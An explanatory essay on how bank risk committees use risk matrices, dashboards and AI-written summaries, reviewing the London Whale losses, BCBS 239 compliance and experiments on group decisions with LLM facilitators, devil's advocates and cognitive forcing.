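Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied how oil and gas engineers use risk matrices. They found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices and dropped those published before 2000, according to *Risk management*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers journal JPT. Of the rest, 68 both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30. In his 2013 thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices*, Thomas asked whether matrices lead to better decisions.

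The faults they describe include Cox's range compression and centring bias, people's tendency to avoid the extreme categories and crowd their ratings into the middle. Another is that an arbitrary choice of scoring can change the order of the risks. Suppose a bank scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and multiplies them. A very unlikely disaster scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a slightly likelier, moderate loss scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the moderate loss ranks higher. If the bank reverses the numbering of the same categories, so that 1 is the worst, the disaster scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the moderate loss 4 × 3 = 12. A lower score now means a greater risk, so the disaster ranks higher.

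Small changes in the cut-offs between categories can also change the ranking, as Bratvold said in a talk covered by Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. All the published matrices his team checked distorted the scale of the underlying numbers on at least one axis, but the team did not measure how much money anyone lost by following them.

An LLM given only the colours will repeat these errors in fluent prose, for instance by writing that loan B "remains within tolerance". If it also has the figures behind the colours, it can report that B has the largest expected loss. The committee depends on whoever sets up the tool to include those figures.

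### Evidence that dashboards help

Berman and Israeli (2022), in *The Value of Descriptive Analytics*, studied more than 1,500 online retailers that adopted the same analytics dashboard at different times. The dashboard described sales and customers but recommended nothing. They compared each adopter's sales after adoption with a weighted average of other retailers' sales, with the weights chosen so that the average had followed a similar path before adoption. Adopters' average weekly revenue rose by 4% to 10% relative to this comparison. Retailers that adopted the dashboard but did not use it gained nothing.

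Berman and Israeli think retailers gained because the dashboard let them monitor whether other tools they had added were working, such as software for managing customer relationships and personalising their websites. Price changes and better-targeted advertising did not explain the gain. Retailers sold a wider range of products and earned more from repeat customers, but the average basket stayed the same size.

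The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *The Value of Data Analytics* (2019), estimated it at 13% to 20%, using a smaller sample and a different method. Retailers also chose when to adopt and whether to log in, and an owner who checks the figures every morning may be improving the business in other ways. Unlike a risk committee, these retailers could make a change and see its effect on sales within a week.

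*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020), a study of public clinics in Pakistan, offers stronger evidence on the effect of a red rating. The researchers worked with the health department of Punjab, where doctors were present at only 24% of rural clinics during opening hours. Inspectors recorded absences on a smartphone app, which sent the records to a dashboard for senior officials. The dashboard showed a clinic in red if more than three of its seven staff were absent.

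The researchers compared clinics just over that line with clinics just under it, which should otherwise have been similar. The red flag raised doctors' attendance from 23.6% to 41.3%. The standard error was 8.2 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 34 points. Other clinic staff did not attend more often. The researchers could not see what officials did about the flagged clinics, but the effect was larger where officials scored better on tests of personality and motivation. The researchers call this last result speculative.

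They had set the line at three absences because most inspections fell near it, which gave the study the most statistical power. A clinic with three of its seven staff missing therefore stayed unflagged, and its doctor was much less likely to return. A risk committee's thresholds can have the same effect. Members focus on whatever has just crossed a threshold and can miss a problem just short of it because no alert appeared.

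The system as a whole did less well than the red flags. It roughly doubled the inspection rate after six months, but after a year the difference from districts without it was no longer statistically significant. There was also no clear evidence that the extra inspections improved attendance.

### AI on the dashboard

No field experiment appears to have tested AI-written commentary on a risk committee's dashboard. The nearest evidence is *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), in which 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries worked on three tasks about a simulated factory. Some used a dashboard, and others questioned a chatbot based on GPT-4o that drew on the same data.

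| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

Only the gap on the easiest task was statistically significant. Managers with the chatbot found all three tasks less demanding than the dashboard users did, including the hardest, where they were no more accurate. This resembles a false feeling of understanding, but they were no more willing to act on what they had learned without checking it elsewhere. The tasks always came in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison between easy and hard tasks.

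Tests of written explanations are smaller or measure less. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) showed 12 people with university teaching experience a student's dashboard with no explanation, an explanation by teachers or an explanation by an LLM. The participants rated what they saw but made no decisions that could be scored. In the first experiment of *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), data workers rated AI statements about data that came with citations, computer code or neither. Every statement was correct, so higher ratings could not show whether people would catch a wrong one.

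People who read a chart with a slanted title tend to remember the title's message, even when it contradicts the data, according to studies reviewed in *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025). They can recognise that the title is biased and still regard the information as impartial. AI commentary accompanies a chart much as a title does, so if it describes a rise in late payments from 1% to 4.9% as "stable and within appetite", committee members may remember that late payments were stable. But good annotations can improve recall and the interpretation of uncertainty, as *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026) points out.

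AI can do more with a dashboard than describe it. In *Living Dashboards* (2026), six people with dashboards that updated themselves answered 55 of 60 questions correctly, while six people without them answered 43 correctly. *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension* (2024) reports a larger, randomised trial with 117 students. Those whose AI asked them guiding questions about a dashboard understood it better than those whose AI responded only when asked, or those who had guiding questions but no AI. The benefit lasted beyond the session. A committee might therefore learn more from being asked "Which borrowers account for the rise?" than from reading a paragraph describing the rise, though its members have less time than students to work through such questions.

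The 16 dashboard experts interviewed for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) raised the concern that personalised dashboards, which give each reader a different view, could weaken people's shared understanding of the data. Two directors could argue about property lending without realising that their charts cover different loans.

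### From access to action

A warning about the developer changes the bank's exposure only if it gets through six links.

| Link | In the developer's case | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| The information exists | Somebody records the request to defer interest | Very little if nobody recorded it |
| It reaches the member | Management includes it in the pack | Search the pack, but not files it has no access to |
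| She notices it | She sees the request on page 190 | A great deal, if the summary keeps it |
| She interprets it | She realises that deferral may come before default | Compare it with past cases, with some risk of error |
| She believes it | She takes it seriously although the lending team calls it routine | Supply evidence, or persuade her without any |
| Someone with authority acts | The committee stops new lending to the developer | Draft the proposal, but not vote for it |

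AI mainly helps with the middle of this chain, by making warnings in the packs easier to notice. That might have helped at Star Entertainment, where some warnings were in the packs but lay in appendices. But the benefit is limited if the committee rarely acts on the warnings its members notice. If members notice half of the serious warnings in their packs and the committee acts on a fifth of those, it acts on 10% of the total. If AI raises the share noticed to 90%, the committee still acts on only 18%. A committee that noticed only half but acted on 90% of those would act on 45%. These figures cover only warnings that deserve a response, since many warnings are false and a committee should not act on them all.

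Directors report problems with both the information they receive and how they make decisions. In a 2026 survey by the software seller Board Intelligence, 86% said that rigid or inconsistent decision-making had contributed to a delayed, rushed or poor decision in the past six months, according to Governance Intelligence's *Boards forced to rethink decision-making in the AI era, effectiveness index shows* (2026). Between 78% and 84% said the same of poor information, preparation or board skills.

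### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers make their debt payments. The bank's Chief Investment Office held the positions in London, and they grew so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. A US Senate subcommittee reconstructed the losses in a March 2013 report.

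The portfolio tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The unit's risk limits flagged this as intended. From January to the end of April, the unit breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. By mid-April, it had exceeded its limit on sensitivity to small changes in credit prices by more than 1,000%. Traders, risk staff and managers routinely received reports of the breaches. According to the subcommittee, they mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

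Another measure, value at risk (VaR), estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. In January, the unit's positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the limit from $125 million to $140 million. By the end of the month, the unit had switched to a new VaR model, which cut the unit's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million without making the positions any safer. A dashboard with one line for VaR would have shown a sharp improvement while the portfolio kept growing.

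The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. JPMorgan's internal investigation found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. Since the sum is twice the average, this halved the result and probably made the market look less volatile than it was. The bank went back to the old model in May.

A third measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly the amount it later lost. A senior risk officer in the unit dismissed the figure as "garbage". Traders had also begun to value their positions too favourably, and the bank later reduced its reported first-quarter income by $660 million before tax.

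Inside the unit, much of the information existed, reached the right people and caught their attention. The failure came when they had to believe it and act on it. People with authority did respond to the VaR breach, but they changed the limit and the model while the positions kept growing. An LLM could have counted the breaches and pointed out that VaR had halved while the portfolio was expanding. That comparison might have embarrassed someone into asking questions, but managers had already explained away hundreds of breach reports and could have explained away the LLM's summary too.

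For the directors, the process failed much earlier. A review by JPMorgan's board found that management had not raised the concerns with the board's risk policy committee in time, so no summary of that committee's papers could have revealed them. An AI tool with direct access to the limit reports could have alerted the directors, but only if the bank had decided to give directors that access.

### What bank regulators expect

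The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published its principles on risk data and reporting, known as BCBS 239, in January 2013. They came after the London Whale losses but grew mainly out of the 2008 financial crisis, when many banks could not quickly add up what they stood to lose if another bank failed. The eleven principles that apply to banks require them to govern their risk data properly, to gather it completely, accurately and fast enough to be useful in a crisis, and to give decision-makers accurate, clear and timely reports.

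Compliance is poor. The Basel Committee (2023) reviewed 31 of the world's most important banks and concluded that all of them had more work to do to reach or maintain full compliance. Only two complied fully, and no principle was fully implemented at every bank, according to the risk managers' association GARP (2026). The average rating on a four-point scale rose by just 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. The accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars (2024) notes that average ratings for governance, timeliness, accuracy of reports and clarity fell over the same period.

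These scores describe banks in 2022, and nobody has published a newer count. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, describes problems but gives no scores. Some banks still struggle to produce accurate reports on request during a crisis, and the committee suggests practising in calm periods. Many also find it hard to trace a reported figure back to its source.

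The principles mostly concern the early steps between information and action. Full compliance might have exposed the spreadsheet error and the favourable valuations at JPMorgan sooner, but it would not have made anyone act on the 330 breaches.

According to the newsletter, banks' use of AI for this work is still at an early stage, and the results depend on data quality. A bank that cannot trace its late-payment figure to the underlying loans can still have an LLM write a confidently worded paragraph about it, and a director will not be able to tell from the text that the figure is untraceable. She can ask the chief risk officer to trace one dashboard figure back to the loan files. The time this takes gives some indication of how traceable the other figures are.

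## How committees use AI material in discussion

Most experiments on AI advice have tested people deciding alone. A risk committee discusses the material before it votes, and discussion can correct one member's mistake or spread it to others. If an AI summary omits the developer's request to defer interest, a member who read page 190 can still raise it. But members also rely on the same papers, defer to the chair or the former banker, and agree more readily as the meeting runs late.

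*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. In the experiment, 326 crowdworkers predicted whether American defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a commercial algorithm. Some decided alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more or less accurate.

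In the chat logs, members used the recommendation as a starting point and sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed, which may explain this result. A committee split three to three on the developer's loan could do the same, in effect giving the AI the casting vote. Groups whose members had more varied ways of thinking followed the algorithm less but were no more accurate. But groups were more confident than individuals when they overruled a wrong recommendation, and their decisions were fairer by one measure, because they were more equally accurate across different groups of defendants.

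### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows. Suppose three members are deciding on the developer's loan and every fact deserves equal weight. All three know two reasons to approve it: the developer has a long record with the bank, and the loan pays a high fee. Each also knows one reason to refuse it that the others don't know. The former banker has heard that the largest tenant is leaving, the lawyer knows of a planning dispute, and the accountant knows that the developer owes money to its builders.

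Each of the three members sees the same two reasons to approve and a different reason to refuse, so without discussion they would all vote to approve. Together they have three reasons to refuse and only two to approve. If only the lawyer speaks up, mentioning the planning dispute, no member has more reasons to refuse than to approve. At least two members have to share their reasons before that changes for anyone.

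The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced such tasks in 1985, and later studies found that groups often fail them. Members spend much of the discussion on what everyone already knows. They tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer and discount facts against it. They also give less weight to a fact that only one person can vouch for than to one that somebody else can confirm.

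An AI summary of the board pack adds to the information all three members share, which helps if the warning is in the pack. But the summary cannot include what the former banker heard at a dinner, and it gives the committee more shared material to discuss instead of that.

### Two experiments with an AI facilitator

An LLM can also join the discussion as a facilitator, which helps the group talk but has no vote. Two experiments tested this with hidden profiles. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) asked groups to choose a city for an international sporting event, and *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked them to choose a professor.

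Neither LLM had the right answer or the facts that members held, and neither recommended a choice. The experiments therefore tested help with discussion rather than the AI recommendations a committee might find in its pack.

| | Choosing a city | Choosing a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Members' starting information | All five saw more in favour of the same wrong city | Each of the three saw more in favour of a different candidate, one of them the best |
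| How to find the best option | Weigh good and bad facts | Count "exceptional" ratings |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the LLM wrote | Every 90 seconds, and whenever a member addressed it | When it rated a message as likely enough to help |
| What it did | Drew people out and kept a list of pros and cons | Summarised, encouraged quiet members and argued against an early consensus |
| Bonus for a right answer | None | $1.50 each if all three chose correctly |
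| Right without help | 31% | 32.6% |
| Right with the LLM | 23% | 56.5% |

In the city experiment, groups facilitated by the LLM mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups. The LLM seems to have done this by getting quiet members to speak. It addressed somebody by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the ordinary participants who facilitated other groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the LLM's groups and in 39% of unaided groups.

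The additional facts did not lead to better decisions. The fall from 31% to 23% could be due to chance, but the experiment was large enough that a gain of more than about six percentage points is unlikely. Human facilitators and a written reminder to share information did not help either. Members of all the groups rated their own performance highly, although most groups had chosen the wrong city.

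In the professor experiment, the LLM wrote privately to each member in some groups and to everyone at once in others. With each version, 26 of 46 groups made the right decision, compared with 15 of 46 unaided groups. People preferred the LLM that wrote to everyone and rated it significantly higher on seven of eight questions, although it did not lead to more right decisions.

### More agreement or better choices?

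Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. If two did and the third did not, the group failed. The LLM could therefore raise the score by helping members agree, even if it did not help them choose. The paper's odds ratios for unanimous voting imply these results for the 46 groups in each condition:

| | No LLM | LLM wrote to each member | LLM wrote to the group |
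|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Half of the groups without an LLM agreed, compared with 82% of those with one. Among groups that agreed, 65% were right without an LLM and 69% with one. Most of the improvement therefore came from groups that would otherwise have stayed split. Unanimous mistakes also became somewhat more common.

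The transcripts support the same conclusion. At least two of the three members ended the discussion with enough information to identify the best candidate in 39% of groups, both with and without an LLM. This share was 50% when the LLM wrote to everyone and 28% when it wrote privately, but the number of correct decisions was the same.

About three quarters of the additional agreements were on the best candidate, so the LLM did more than hurry groups towards any answer. But a risk committee can usually decide by majority. If half of the groups whose members disagreed had a majority for the best candidate, a majority vote would have been right in about 58% of unaided groups and 66% of groups with an LLM, a gain of eight points instead of 24.

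### Why the two results differ

Differences in how much members agreed probably explain part of the gap between the experiments' results. In the city experiment, everyone started with a reason to prefer the same wrong city, so agreeing was easy. In 254 of the 281 groups, all members reported the same group decision, which left the LLM few disagreements to resolve. In the professor experiment, each candidate began with one supporter. Getting three people who prefer different candidates to listen to one another is easier than changing the minds of five people who share the same wrong view.

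Having a rule for choosing also seems to have mattered. Alsobay and colleagues calculated which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad facts that its members had mentioned. By that count, 60% of unaided groups and 63% of groups with the LLM had enough information to choose the best city. The share that actually chose it was about half as large without the LLM and just over a third as large with it. The groups mainly had trouble using the facts, and an LLM that only collected more of them could do little to help. Participants in the professor experiment had a simpler job, because they were told to count the exceptional ratings and were tested on whether they understood. A committee weighing a long record with the bank against a departing tenant has no such rule.

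The LLM in the professor experiment also started with a list of the topics covered by the candidates' ratings, such as teaching and funding, and which member held information on each, though it did not have the ratings themselves. This meant it could prompt a member on a topic that nobody had raised. A bank could give its own LLM a list of directors' backgrounds, but the list would not show that the lawyer happens to know about a planning dispute.

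Other explanations are guesses. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o. Well-timed messages may also help more than regular ones, which some participants in the city experiment found repetitive or rushed. Smaller groups and a bonus for unanimity may have helped too. Because the experiments differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much any single difference mattered.

### An AI devil's advocate

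The LLM's messages against an early consensus might also explain the improvement, but the evidence counts slightly against this. In the professor experiment, the LLM played devil's advocate by naming a rival candidate and giving reasons to prefer them, so that the group had to defend its favoured candidate. These messages reached 76% of participants when the LLM wrote to the whole group and 56% when it wrote privately, but accuracy was the same in both cases. However, Córdova and colleagues did not test the LLM without these messages.

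*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested devil's advocates separately in an earlier experiment, in which 120 small groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members made their own predictions, saw an AI model's prediction and discussed the case, then decided by majority. In some groups, GPT-3.5 argued against either the AI model's prediction or the majority's initial view. It either asked a few questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

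Only the version that challenged the AI model throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was small and barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and with four versions tested, one such result could easily occur by chance. Challenging the majority had no significant effect, which is further reason to doubt that similar messages explain the results of the professor experiment.

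If the result holds, it suggests that a committee would gain more from a challenge to the AI's "refuse" than from a challenge to the majority view. Members might not welcome the challenge, though. People who worked with the most successful version rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a bank that chose a version by asking its directors would probably have dropped the only one that helped.

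A devil's advocate could also help people feel less alone in disagreeing. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group with an LLM devil's advocate said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same, and its effect on decisions was subtle. A new director who disagrees with the chair may value the support, but the committee benefits only if she then speaks up and the others listen.

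### Seven readers and one summary

A shared summary can remove one of a committee's main advantages, which is that different members notice different things. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the pack contains one buried warning and each of seven members independently has a 0.3 chance of noticing it. All seven miss it with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so at least one notices it about 92% of the time.

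Now suppose that all seven read the same AI summary instead. The summary has a 0.8 chance of keeping the warning, and everyone notices the warning if it is there. Each member is far more likely to see the warning than before, but the committee catches it only 80% of the time, because all seven miss it when the summary leaves it out.

If two members also read the full pack, the committee misses the warning only when the summary omits it and both readers overlook it. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10%, so the committee catches the warning about 90% of the time and recovers most of what it lost by relying on the summary.

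Real members do not read independently, because they all read the opening pages closely and tire before the appendices. Suppose that half of all warnings are in the main report, where each member has a 0.5 chance of noticing each one, and half are in an appendix, where the chance is 0.1, so the average is still 0.3. Suppose also that the summary keeps 95% of the warnings in the main report and 65% of those in the appendix, which still averages 80%.

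| Who reads what | Warning in main report | Warning in appendix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven members read the pack | 99% | 52% | 76% |
| Seven members read one summary | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Seven read the summary, and two also read the pack | 99% | 72% | 85% |

The summary now does better than seven readers of the pack, because the readers share habits that remove much of the benefit of having seven people. The two additional readers also help less than before, since they tend to overlook the same appendix that the summary leaves out. A second summary from a different LLM might leave it out too. The chance that at least one of the two summaries keeps the warning is 96% only if their omissions are unrelated.

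A warning also doesn't help the committee if the only member who notices it stays silent. With the original, independent figures, there is a 25% chance that exactly one of the seven members notices it. If a lone member gets the committee to consider the warning only half the time, the chance that the committee considers it falls from 92% to about 79%, which is no better than with the summary. When the summary does keep a warning, everyone knows about it, and groups readily discuss what everyone knows.

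These sums give every caught warning equal value, but a committee may care most about the warnings a summary is likely to omit, such as an unfamiliar risk that the business unit played down.

### When everyone agrees

Agreement is strong evidence only if people, or AI systems, reached their conclusions separately. Suppose three AI advisers are each right 70% of the time on a choice between two options. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If all three are copies of one system, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. Seven directors who read the same summary may also share its errors, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than they realise.

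Tsuchiya and Baba, whose experiment on reoffending found no significant benefit from additional AI advisers, also tested two other tasks, and people did better on both with three advisers than with one. People predicting incomes were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and people predicting whether speed-daters wanted to meet again improved by a similar amount. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the tasks.

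People who had started with the right answer were less likely to keep it when all three advisers were wrong than when only two were. When predicting incomes, they kept it 21% of the time against three wrong advisers and 60% of the time against two. The other tasks showed the same pattern. But a single dissenting adviser also made people less willing to accept good advice. On incomes, they switched from a wrong answer to the majority's right one 46% of the time, compared with 90% when the advisers were unanimous. Dissent may not account for the whole difference, because three advisers may agree more often on easier cases.

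These participants decided alone, so they could not influence one another. In a committee, if one member switches to the unanimous AI view, the next member to speak may count her as independent support for it.

A company secretary might want to test a committee paper on a simulated committee of LLMs before the meeting. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) suggests that the simulation would overstate how much the real committee agrees. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and replaced each person with an LLM agent that started from that person's first answer. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the LLM groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% in a mode that reasons before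 answering.

Agreement did not mean the agents were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with ordinary words such as "maple" and "candle", the groups in reasoning mode still agreed almost every time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The bias toward agreement may depend on the question. In a small comparison with five human groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents converged less than the people did. Deciding how much risk a bank should take resembles both the puzzle and the ethics discussion, so a simulated committee could overstate or understate how much a real one would agree.

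### Executives who asked ChatGPT or one another

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives, the sort of people who sit on boards, saw a chart of Nvidia's share price and forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT alone or to talk in small groups without it, and everyone forecast again.

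Participants who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, though some may have just copied a figure from ChatGPT.

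More than 300 people made forecasts, but the accuracy result rests on Nvidia's share price over one month, and a rally could have made the ChatGPT users look more accurate. Their optimism is less likely to have been due to chance. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that LLMs' forecasts of share returns rely too heavily on past trends, are too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow. An executive who looks at a rising chart and then asks an LLM may only have her first impression repeated, whereas a colleague may ask what happens if the price falls.

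None of the executives both used the AI and discussed the question with others, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion would have corrected the AI's optimism or spread it. Members of a risk committee do both when they read an AI summary before meeting.

### Strangers and colleagues

None of these experiments randomly assigned sitting risk committees to work with or without AI. The groups in the hidden-profile and devil's advocate experiments were strangers who met once, in a text chat, and discussed a problem that did not affect them. Córdova and colleagues point to an experiment in which professionals from a single company developed product ideas. An AI "teammate" brought individuals up to the level of teams but did not significantly improve the teams. These professionals were closer to a committee of colleagues, but inventing a product is very different from deciding whether to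 breach a lending limit.

Directors who have worked together for years may know whose warnings to take seriously, but they also have more to lose by disagreeing than strangers in an online chat do, since the strangers never meet again. A director who delays a developer's loan will face the same committee chair next quarter.

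## Committee procedures that could help, and how to test them

A bank can decide what its directors read first, whether a summary links to its sources and who reads the appendices, though it cannot decide how comfortable directors feel about disagreeing with the chair. Researchers have tested some of these procedures on individuals, but hardly any on committees.

### Recording a view first

Before members see any AI material, they could read the main paper on the developer's loan and send the company secretary one line saying whether they approve, refuse or are undecided, and why. This should limit anchoring, because each member will then have their own view to compare with the AI's.

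Reading order changes how much a summary sways people. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to rate four products from their descriptions, customer reviews and an AI summary in the style of Amazon's. People who read the summary before the reviews moved about 0.9 points towards it on a five-point scale, compared with 0.4 points for those who read it afterwards. The reviews had similar influence whether people read them first or second. But the researchers made every summary clearly favourable or unfavourable, so that half contradicted the reviews, and measured attitudes rather than accuracy.

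Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after assessing written cases themselves. Doctors who gave their own view first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's view first scored nine percentage points higher (*p* = 0.026). The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so moving towards its answer usually helped. Recording a view first is more useful when the AI is weak, but committees often don't know how accurate their AI is.

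The doctors who went first also pasted their answers into the chatbot. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it did not have them. Committee members should therefore not share their views with the chatbot until it has answered.

People may also cling to what they have written. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in their first answer on a five-point scale. Each extra point went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, even after the researchers allowed for whether the person and the AI were right. In a committee, a busy member is also likely to write "approve, subject to discussion" without reading the paper. But if members record their honest views, the bank will have the first answers it needs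 to distinguish over-reliance on the AI from mistakes members would have made anyway.

### Making readers work for the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they make a decision, so that they think before accepting an easy answer. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this before researchers applied the idea to AI.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 participants who were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

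| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals the AI got wrong, though people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. If a committee responded the same way, forcing would be worthwhile for recommendations to approve, where following bad advice does more damage, but harmful for recommendations to refuse. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so answering first was not measurably better than waiting. People found the forced versions more complex, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

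A later test is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three with planted errors. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But people who answered them accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the what-if group did, and not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of judging correctly were less than half those of the group without questions (*p* = 0.002). Participants found the what-if questions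 more helpful. A committee member who asks what would change a recommendation may therefore test her own understanding without getting better at catching errors.

### Warnings and uncertainty marks

A warning takes less effort than answering questions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three changes to GPT-4o's advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two law-school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then again after reading the advice. The researchers supplied right and wrong advice on the admission questions equally often.

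One group saw a standing reminder to verify the advice. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third saw the reasoning but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers the admission questions and leaves out people whose first answer matched the advice.

| Form of advice | Adopted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
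| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both led people to reject significantly more wrong advice. People also adopted less of the right advice, though those decreases could be due to chance. Only the reminder made people significantly more selective (*p* = 0.04), and it did not do so for the jars. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy. The evidence for a reminder is weak because it comes from two admission questions and many comparisons.

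Leaving out the answer also had clear drawbacks on the jars. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to their first attempt, people who weren't shown the answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the ordinary version.

A reminder takes almost no effort to add, but directors who see the same sentence every quarter will probably stop reading it. Highlighting improbable words can miss errors, because a model can assign a high probability to a false statement. A reliability rating for each recommendation, like the one in the trial with 72 doctors, is more promising because it helps members decide which outputs to doubt. A bank could calculate one for a default model with a long record, but would struggle to do so for each sentence of a summary.

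### Links to source passages

Links make checking easier, as the link to clause 14.2 did for the developer's credit limit. Warren's fact-checkers used them, but Melumad and Yun's learners seldom did. Highlighting passages may not be enough either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that inline highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance.

A committee could divide the checking among its members. Suppose a summary has 40 linked claims, one of which is wrong, and each of six members opens five links. If each member chooses at random, there is a 55% chance that somebody opens the link for the wrong claim. If the company secretary assigns the links so that no two members check the same one, the chance rises to 75%. Whoever opens that link still has to notice the mistake, and the summary will have no link for a warning it left out.

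### Assigning the full papers

Somebody has to read the full papers to find what a summary omits. In the earlier invented example, two readers of the full pack raised a committee's chance of catching a buried warning by five to ten percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested this with a real committee.

This procedure takes considerable time. Directors reportedly spend about four hours on an average 220-page pack, or about 65 seconds a page, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a report by the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland and the software seller Board Intelligence. The assigned readers need more time than that, or they will skim the appendices as everyone else does.

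Two people should read the papers before the summary, so that the summary does not determine what they look for. They should read the same appendices, so that each can confirm what the other finds. The chair could then open the item by asking them what the summary left out.

When a committee assigns the reading to some members, the others may treat this as permission not to read. Assigned reading can add to each member's own review but, as the Centro case made clear, can't replace it.

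### Planting known errors

Members rarely see an AI error exposed, so they have little reason to keep looking for one. A company secretary could put a false figure in a practice summary, see whether anybody catches it and reveal it before the meeting ends. Airport security systems similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

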